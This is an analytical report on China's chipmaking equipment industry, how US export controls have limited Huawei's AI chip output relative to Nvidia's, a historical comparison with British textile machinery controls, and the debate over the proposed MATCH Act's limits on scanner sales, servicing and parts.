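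Rapid growth has also attracted too many companies. In November 2026 Wang Zhiyue, who runs an association of Chinese equipment makers, complained that dozens of firms were selling nearly identical products and fighting price wars. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) quotes him as saying about ten companies are developing lithography machines, and other fields often have more than ten or even 20. The problem is worst in packaging and testing equipment, which is easier to make. In March, industry leaders, including the heads of Naura and YMTC, had called the sector "small, fragmented, and weak".

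This crowding reduces the benefit of a protected market. Chipmakers have a limited number of engineers and wafers for testing new machines. If ten companies with similar machines split that testing equally, each gets a tenth of the practice a single supplier would get. Price wars also leave less money for research. Mergers may help. In 2026 Naura took control of Kingsemi, which makes resist coating machines, and AMEC bought a controlling stake in Hangzhou Sizone. Wang expects the difficult period to last another three to five years.

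### Why etching machines improve beside ASML scanners

The controls have created unusually good conditions for Chinese makers of etching and deposition machines, because they removed American competitors from important factories but left ASML's scanners running there.

Engineers can only test an etching machine properly on a wafer that already carries a good pattern. If the pattern was printed by an ASML scanner that has worked reliably for years, engineers who find a badly cut trench can look for the fault in the new etching machine. If the scanner were also new, they would first have to find out which machine caused the fault. A reliable ASML scanner therefore helps AMEC improve its etching machines.

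Multipatterning gives Chinese toolmakers more practice because it requires so much extra coating and etching. They also get a lot of practice from memory factories. AMEC's machines for cutting deep, narrow holes are in high-volume use at YMTC and CXMT, which lost access to American equipment in January 2025. By the end of 2024 AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers, the compartments in which a machine processes wafers, and Naura says it has installed 3,000. American Affairs argues that this experience has moved both companies from copying foreign designs to improving their own, and that they will later apply what they have learned to logic chips.

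American Affairs also reports that YMTC has an all-domestic production line and plans an all-domestic third factory. "All-domestic" probably excludes lithography, because YMTC reportedly has enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion and would have little need for them if Chinese scanners were good enough.

### AI chips as a measure of effect

The main purpose of the controls is to limit China's supply of advanced chips, especially those used to train and run AI models. The controls look more successful when judged by that aim than by the growth of Naura and AMEC.

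Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the American market leader. They work for the research group Epoch AI, which measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022:

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
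|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average per chip, in H100s | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is on average six to seven times as powerful. These figures describe performance on paper, and Huawei's real disadvantage is probably larger because its software is less mature.

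Estimates of China's AI chip output vary widely, but Huawei is far behind Nvidia even on a high estimate. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, while Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, had used 800,000 as a deliberately generous assumption and still found that Huawei produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. McGuire calls this evidence that the controls are working. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has also shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand in China.

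Huawei's biggest constraint in 2026 is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI's full report estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. About 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and the other 750,000 will use slower memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

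Processors could also become a bottleneck if SMIC's yields are low. Each Ascend chip contains two processor dies (pieces of silicon), so 1.5 million chips need 3 million working dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. With 30 working dies per wafer, Huawei would need 14 percent of that capacity. American Affairs cites reports of single-digit yields from wafers that hold about 60 dies. With eight working dies per wafer, Huawei would need 52 percent. SMIC also has to make phone chips and serve other designers. Huawei may have needed less of SMIC's capacity so far because TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for it in 2023 and 2024.

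The equipment controls explain only part of the gap. Without EUV, SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips, which accounts for a roughly twofold difference in performance. The rest comes from chip size, design and power use, although low yields also lead Huawei to use smaller dies. The memory shortage comes partly from the 2024 ban on selling HBM to China and partly from CXMT's late start in making HBM.

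Data centres provide a separate check. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres in China. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, and Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably contained. They estimated that the site's capacity in November 2026 would be the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12 percent at the top of the interval. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

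Chinese companies have more computing power than these figures show, because they also use foreign chips. Equipment controls do not stop them from renting these chips in data centres abroad. ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, cites a South China Morning Post report that they will rent the equivalent of one million H100s this way in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is slightly more than Huawei's output for the year.

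Low domestic chip output is also an odd measure of what the controls achieved. Without controls, Huawei could have its chips made at TSMC, and Chinese AI companies could buy from Nvidia. SMIC might then make fewer AI chips than it does now. The controls may well have raised China's domestic production while reducing the total computing power it could obtain.

### The comparison with British textile machinery

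Sceptics of export controls often point to Britain's attempt to keep its textile technology at home during the Industrial Revolution. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* argues that Britain could keep its machines fairly easily, but not the knowledge in people's heads.

Britain passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, according to Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*. Parliament repealed many of the restrictions in 1824 and 1825 but controlled machinery exports until 1843. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found from government records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against getting caught.

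For a long time, English textile machines were of little use abroad without people who understood them. In 1783 a spinning mule, an advanced machine for making yarn, reached Philadelphia from England. Joseph Hague, who had already built a simpler spinning machine there, could not put it together. A few years later Samuel Slater left Derbyshire for America after reading that Pennsylvania was rewarding machine builders. He knew how the English machines worked and soon had them spinning cotton in Rhode Island. China's EUV project similarly depends on former ASML engineers because they understand the machines.

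By the 1820s British experts disagreed about what foreigners still needed. Henry Maudslay and other London engineers told Parliament that the French could copy the machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Textile manufacturers thought the French would need a full-size machine. The engineer William Fairbairn said the French had obtained machines but "failed in setting them to work". Jeremy thinks Maudslay overestimated the French because he had precision tools that they lacked. Self-interest may also have influenced both groups, since engineers stood to gain from selling machines abroad and manufacturers would face more competition. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* in 1832 that the ban had sacrificed the makers of machines. American toolmakers make similar complaints today.

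France also provides evidence on whether a protected market helps. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade kept British yarn out of some French regions better than others. The economist Réka Juhász found that the better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity and kept the advantage for decades. This happened even though Britain had mostly kept its engineers and skilled workers at home, according to the American Economic Association (2017). But in the 1840s a typical French spinning firm still used no steam-powered machines. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, suggests that protection itself may have kept hand-powered machinery in use. Chinese toolmakers could likewise sell many machines for 28 nm factories without getting much closer to matching ASML's technology.

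The comparison is weakest on enforcement and complexity. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research, points out that British customs officers could rarely catch smugglers, whereas even foreign companies now obey American rules for fear of penalties. A good mechanic could build a spinning jenny, but a scanner needs thousands of specialised parts from several countries and regular servicing. But Britain could act alone, while today's controls depend on the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreeing.

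The British case also doesn't show that controls fail quickly. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, and Slater got a machine of that type working in America about twenty years later. The ban may not have caused that delay, since the American Revolution fell in the same period. But the delay was longer than today's lag in immersion scanners, and far longer than the three or four years by which American officials once hoped to keep Chinese chipmakers behind.

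## The MATCH Act and the dispute over sales, servicing and parts

Chinese chipmakers can still buy immersion scanners because the Netherlands and Japan have looser export controls than the United States. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give both governments a deadline to adopt American restrictions. If they missed it, the United States would itself apply the restrictions to their toolmakers.

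### What the bill covers

A bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in April 2026. It covers all immersion scanners, cobalt deposition machines, etching machines that work at very low temperatures, and machines for making through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked chips such as HBM. It also covers any equipment that already needs a licence to go anywhere in China.

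Officials would add other machines that Chinese toolmakers cannot match. A Chinese machine would count as a match only if advanced chipmakers outside China were as willing to use it as the market leader's, considering its cost, speed, reliability and precision. Chinese toolmakers would also have to make enough of these machines to meet 75 percent of demand from China and the other countries the bill targets. No broad category of Chinese machine is close to that share, even by the industry association's localisation rates.

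The ban on these machines would apply throughout China. A broader ban would stop SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT, YMTC and all Chinese toolmakers from buying even ordinary equipment or parts over which the United States can claim jurisdiction. The broader ban helps explain why CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists Canon as one of the bill's main targets, although Canon makes no immersion scanners. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt.

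Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and Washington could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department would have to control exports and servicing from any ally that had not complied.

Washington can reach foreign companies because their machines contain American technology. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) said that advanced machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on parts that only American companies make. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could forbid the use of such parts in machines for China. It could also claim jurisdiction over machines with any American content, or with a chip presumably made using American tools or software, which would include almost any modern machine. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that companies that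 defied the rules could face fines, lose access to American technology or have assets seized.

ChinaTalk thought the first House and Senate versions differed mainly in tone. The differences became more substantial in April, when the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
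| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Last possible deadline if enacted on 31 December 2026 | 28 August 2027 | 27 October 2027 |
| New sales | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no clear presumption of denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

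Under the Senate bill, ASML would have to stop servicing its machines at the restricted companies. Under the House version, the Commerce Department could block new scanners but still let ASML repair old ones, though one clause makes this less certain. Officials would certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and this wording comes directly after a clause about the presumption of denial for exports. It could mean that servicing faces the same presumption, or only that the United States and its allies should treat applications alike.

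### Where the bill stands

Congress is considering the MATCH Act as part of its annual defence bill. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, a margin that was narrow mainly because Democrats objected to the war in Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed the MATCH Act and two related bills on AI chips. But on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to be added to the defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

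Early on 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's warning that the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. Later that day, a senior House Republican released a defence bill that included the act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it. A delay is possible, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

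McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical machines that China can now buy. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other news reports, adds that the new text would press allies to stop servicing machines in Chinese factories. Neither article covers parts for Chinese toolmakers or whether the Senate's or the House's treatment of servicing prevailed.

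### Stopping new sales

A sales ban would block purchases of foreign tools, which have done the most to shorten Chinese chipmakers' lag. The bill applies to Nikon as well as ASML, so chipmakers could not get around the ban by switching to Nikon, their main alternative. In the lag model, the wait for new scanners would rise from zero to the time Chinese toolmakers need to build good enough ones.

Chinese chipmakers would not feel the full effect for several years. They have an estimated 270 ASML scanners that can make 7 nm chips, and CXMT and YMTC reportedly have enough for three years of expansion. Chinese chipmakers could also buy more before the ban started. China bought roughly 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024. At that pace, it could buy another 59 in 240 days or 74 in 300, if ASML could deliver them. Under both versions of the bill, officials must report on how they are preventing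 stockpiling before they can grant an extension.

The ban would also leave installed scanners in place. SMIC could try to take over scanners from factories that make less important chips. The bill would require a licence even for transfers within China, but American officials would struggle to detect them.

### Stopping servicing

A servicing ban could have an effect sooner, because it would affect scanners already making chips. In an immersion scanner, a laser fires pulses whose timing can vary by no more than a few trillionths of a second. The light passes through nearly flawless lenses while the wafer and photomask move at high speed, aligned to within a few nanometres. Technicians have to keep these systems in adjustment and replace parts that wear out.

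The Senate bill's definition of servicing covers work that toolmakers do for customers after a sale, including installing, calibrating, testing and repairing machines, diagnosing faults, updating software, and training the factory's staff. It also covers adjusting the production process and sharing good maintenance practices from elsewhere in the industry. Repairs keep a scanner running, while process adjustments and training can raise a factory's yields. Under the House version, the Commerce Department could license repairs and refuse to license the other services.

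According to McGuire, allied companies still keep staff at advanced Chinese factories, including those of SMIC and Huawei. He thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for the bill, also says immersion scanners need constant servicing.

American machines provide a partial test of this view. After the rules of October 2022, American toolmakers stopped all on-site and remote maintenance at China's advanced factories, which still operate four years later. SMIC has had trouble with yields and idle machines, but it has expanded its 7 nm production. This suggests that a servicing ban would make production more expensive and less reliable without ending it. However, scanners may be harder to maintain than etching machines, and McGuire attributes part of SMIC's progress to ASML and other companies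 from allied countries that stayed.

Chinese factories can prepare by taking parts from surplus scanners, buying used parts and hiring former ASML engineers. They can also reserve their best machines for the finest layers. A scanner whose overlay has worsened from 1.5 to 5 nm can no longer print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip, but it can still print coarse ones. At the earlier estimate of 3,300 wafers a month per scanner, SMIC's forecast capacity of 60,000 advanced wafers a month would need about 18 scanners, only 7 percent of the 270 suitable machines.

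A servicing ban might therefore reduce China's output of memory and older chips well before it stopped SMIC from making AI processors. But if all the scanners depend on a part or a calibration that only ASML can provide, they would fail at about the same time, and spare machines would not help for long.

### Stopping parts for Chinese toolmakers

Cutting off foreign parts would put China's toolmakers further behind, while the other two measures would mainly set back its chipmakers. American companies already cannot supply most of the large Chinese toolmakers, but McGuire says allied countries restrict only parts specially designed for export-controlled machines.

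The House version directs officials to consider adding parts to the list, including light sources, lasers, optics, electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place, and the generators that power etching machines. A parts ban would hurt Chinese toolmakers as soon as their stocks ran out. Aishengna, for example, needs Japanese parts for its immersion scanner. AMEC bought about 40 percent of the parts in its etching machines from outside China in 2024, so a ban could also hurt companies that are close to competing with the world leaders.

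A ban on parts would be the hardest of the three to enforce. A scanner is large, rare and easy to trace to its maker, while a pump can pass through several dealers before it reaches a toolmaker. China's EUV team already buys parts through intermediaries. Complicated parts that only one company makes, such as lenses from Zeiss, would be much easier to control. The ban would also give Chinese parts makers a protected market, as earlier controls did for AMEC and Naura.

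### How many scanners China would have to replace

If the installed scanners eventually stopped working, China would need domestic replacements. The pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein estimates that China has about 350 immersion scanners in operation, close to the 343 that Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026, although both numbers may come from the same data. He values the scanners at over $25 billion, or more than $71 million each. TrendForce puts the top price of a DUV scanner at $50 million, so his total is probably too high unless he means the cost of replacing them with the newest models.

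The earlier figure of 1,400 ASML machines is far higher because it includes measuring equipment and presumably dry scanners. It still matters for a servicing ban, because ASML could no longer maintain any of its equipment at the restricted companies.

Aishengna reportedly plans to build about 20 immersion scanners in 2027. At that rate, replacing 350 would take 17.5 years. The time changes a lot if Aishengna expands, or if its scanners are only half as fast as ASML's and it therefore has to build 700:

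| Production from 2027 | Equally fast scanners | Half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 every year | 17.5 years | 35 years |
| 20 in the first year, then 20 more each year | 5.4 years | 7.9 years |
| 20 in the first year, then doubling each year | 4.2 years | 5.1 years |

The last row is implausible because Aishengna would have to be building 320 scanners a year by the fifth year, about two and a half times what ASML expects to ship in 2026. The middle row is also demanding, since Aishengna would have to nearly match ASML's current output within six years. However, China would not have to replace every scanner at once, and scanners in foreign-owned factories could keep ASML's support.

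These numbers don't account for quality. The first Aishengna scanners are being validated at 28 nm. If they cannot print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip, 350 of them would not replace any of the ASML scanners that SMIC uses for those layers.

### McGuire's case and its critics

McGuire, who helped develop export controls at the White House, argues that the equipment controls work but have too many gaps. Equipment accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced factory, and he considers it harder for China to copy than almost anything else. He wants countrywide controls because lists of companies cannot keep up with how fast China builds factories and sets up new firms. He points out that under the current rules, American companies lose sales to companies in allied countries.

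His evidence is strongest on the gaps. SMIC's most advanced factory cannot buy American equipment but still gets machines and maintenance from allied countries. In November 2025 he told Congress that a factory with only Chinese machines could probably reach just 90 nm, an estimate that is already somewhat dated. If the new immersion scanners pass validation, Chinese lithography could reach 28 nm within a few years, though that is still far from 7 nm.

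ASML argues that a ban would speed up Chinese development, and its supplier Zeiss has also called export controls counterproductive. Both companies would lose business under a ban. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's sales at risk at up to $9 billion. But their argument is stronger than it was in 2022, because Aishengna now has a scanner in testing, and a ban would make chipmakers much more willing to work on the scanner's faults.

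How much this would speed up Aishengna depends on whether it can still get Japanese parts. If Congress banned scanner sales but left those parts available, Aishengna would gain eager customers and could still build machines for them. If Aishengna lost the parts too, it would have more demand than it could meet. ASML's argument is therefore much more convincing against a ban on sales alone than against the whole bill.

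### The engineer's warning about the fleet

@lithos_graphein goes further than ASML, claiming that letting some immersion scanners into China would keep domestic rivals out forever because chipmakers would always choose ASML. He also sees no urgency, because he thinks the chips China makes with its current scanners will become obsolete as the rest of the world moves on. Nikon's very low sales of immersion scanners support his point about competition.

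But Nikon had no government that could order factories to buy its machines. SMIC tested a Chinese scanner in 2025, while ASML was still selling to China, so ASML's presence has not kept Chinese scanners out altogether. It may still keep them away from the hardest layers, where their makers would learn the most. "Forever" would also require Chinese chipmakers to trust foreign supplies, which YMTC stopped doing in 2019.

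His objection to a servicing ban is more original. ASML's scanners constantly produce data about their own condition, which ASML uses to improve its designs. He says even the factories that run the scanners cannot see this data. If ASML had to leave, he expects Aishengna to take over servicing 350 scanners, take them apart and get access to the data. He thinks Aishengna could then build the scanners that export controls now deny to China.

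Some of this could happen without a ban. Chinese teams already take DUV machines apart, and nothing physically prevents a chipmaker from giving them a scanner. But the chipmaker would lose the machine's output and might lose ASML's support. Under a servicing ban, it would have no ASML support to lose. Chipmakers would also have no better option than letting Aishengna's engineers work on their ASML scanners every day.

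The data are a weaker part of the argument. If factories cannot read them now, ASML's departure would not change that. Aishengna would have to break into the software or fit its own sensors and controls. Even then, it would have to work out what the readings mean, which ASML learned over decades of designing the machines.

McGuire and @lithos_graphein disagree most about whether the scanners would keep running. If the scanners soon stopped, as McGuire expects, China would lose chips and Aishengna would get little data from them, although it could still study the parts. If Chinese engineers kept them running, China would lose less output and learn more. The most likely result is probably in between, where the scanners run less often and less accurately and Chinese engineers learn from the failures. China would then make fewer chips in the first years of a ban but might later have better scanners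 of its own.

### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government rejected the bill in November 2026. It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds that the government cited sovereignty and economic risk. Prime Minister Jetten and Trade Minister Sjoerdsma promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill, and Sjoerdsma arranged to travel to Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

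This objection is about who decides, so it would apply even if McGuire were right about every technical question. Supporters of the bill reply that consultation has had years to work. According to ChinaTalk, Congress has concluded that the allies' grace period is over. The bill leaves room for diplomacy, but allies could choose only how to reach the result Washington wants. An ally that adopts equivalent controls would keep control of its own licences, and the Senate version recommends offering incentives.

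The dispute also affects whether the controls would last. A government that resents a ban may do only what the law requires and give less help investigating violations than one that agrees with it. Foreign toolmakers would have more reason to remove American parts from their machines, as one Japanese company was reportedly already doing. The bill's zero percent threshold makes that very difficult in the short run, but if companies succeeded over ten or fifteen years, Washington would lose the leverage the bill depends on.

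### Evidence that could settle the dispute

ASML could settle much of the argument about servicing with its own records. They should show how often an immersion scanner needs a part that nobody else makes, and how far its overlay drifts between calibrations. Evidence that a scanner can run for three years with routine care would support @lithos_graphein's view, while evidence that it fails within months would support McGuire's. Without those records, outsiders could look at how well China's advanced factories have maintained their American machines since 2022, particularly the measuring machines, which are also delicate optical instruments.

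The best evidence on sales would be how Chinese chipmakers behave while they can still buy from ASML. If SMIC ordered more Aishengna scanners without official pressure and used them for its finest layers, continued ASML sales would not be keeping rivals out. If SMIC used them only to satisfy officials, @lithos_graphein's view would look stronger. After a ban, SMIC's purchases would no longer help settle the question, because it would have to buy Chinese scanners whether or not they were any good.

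Aishengna's dependence on Japanese parts would be easier to test. If the parts stopped coming and it still built 20 scanners in a year without drawing on a stockpile, foreign parts would matter less than McGuire believes.

If a ban turned out badly, Washington could start licensing sales or repairs again within weeks, but it could not undo what Chinese engineers had learned from the scanners in the meantime. It also could not take back scanners that ASML had delivered while Congress waited for better evidence.
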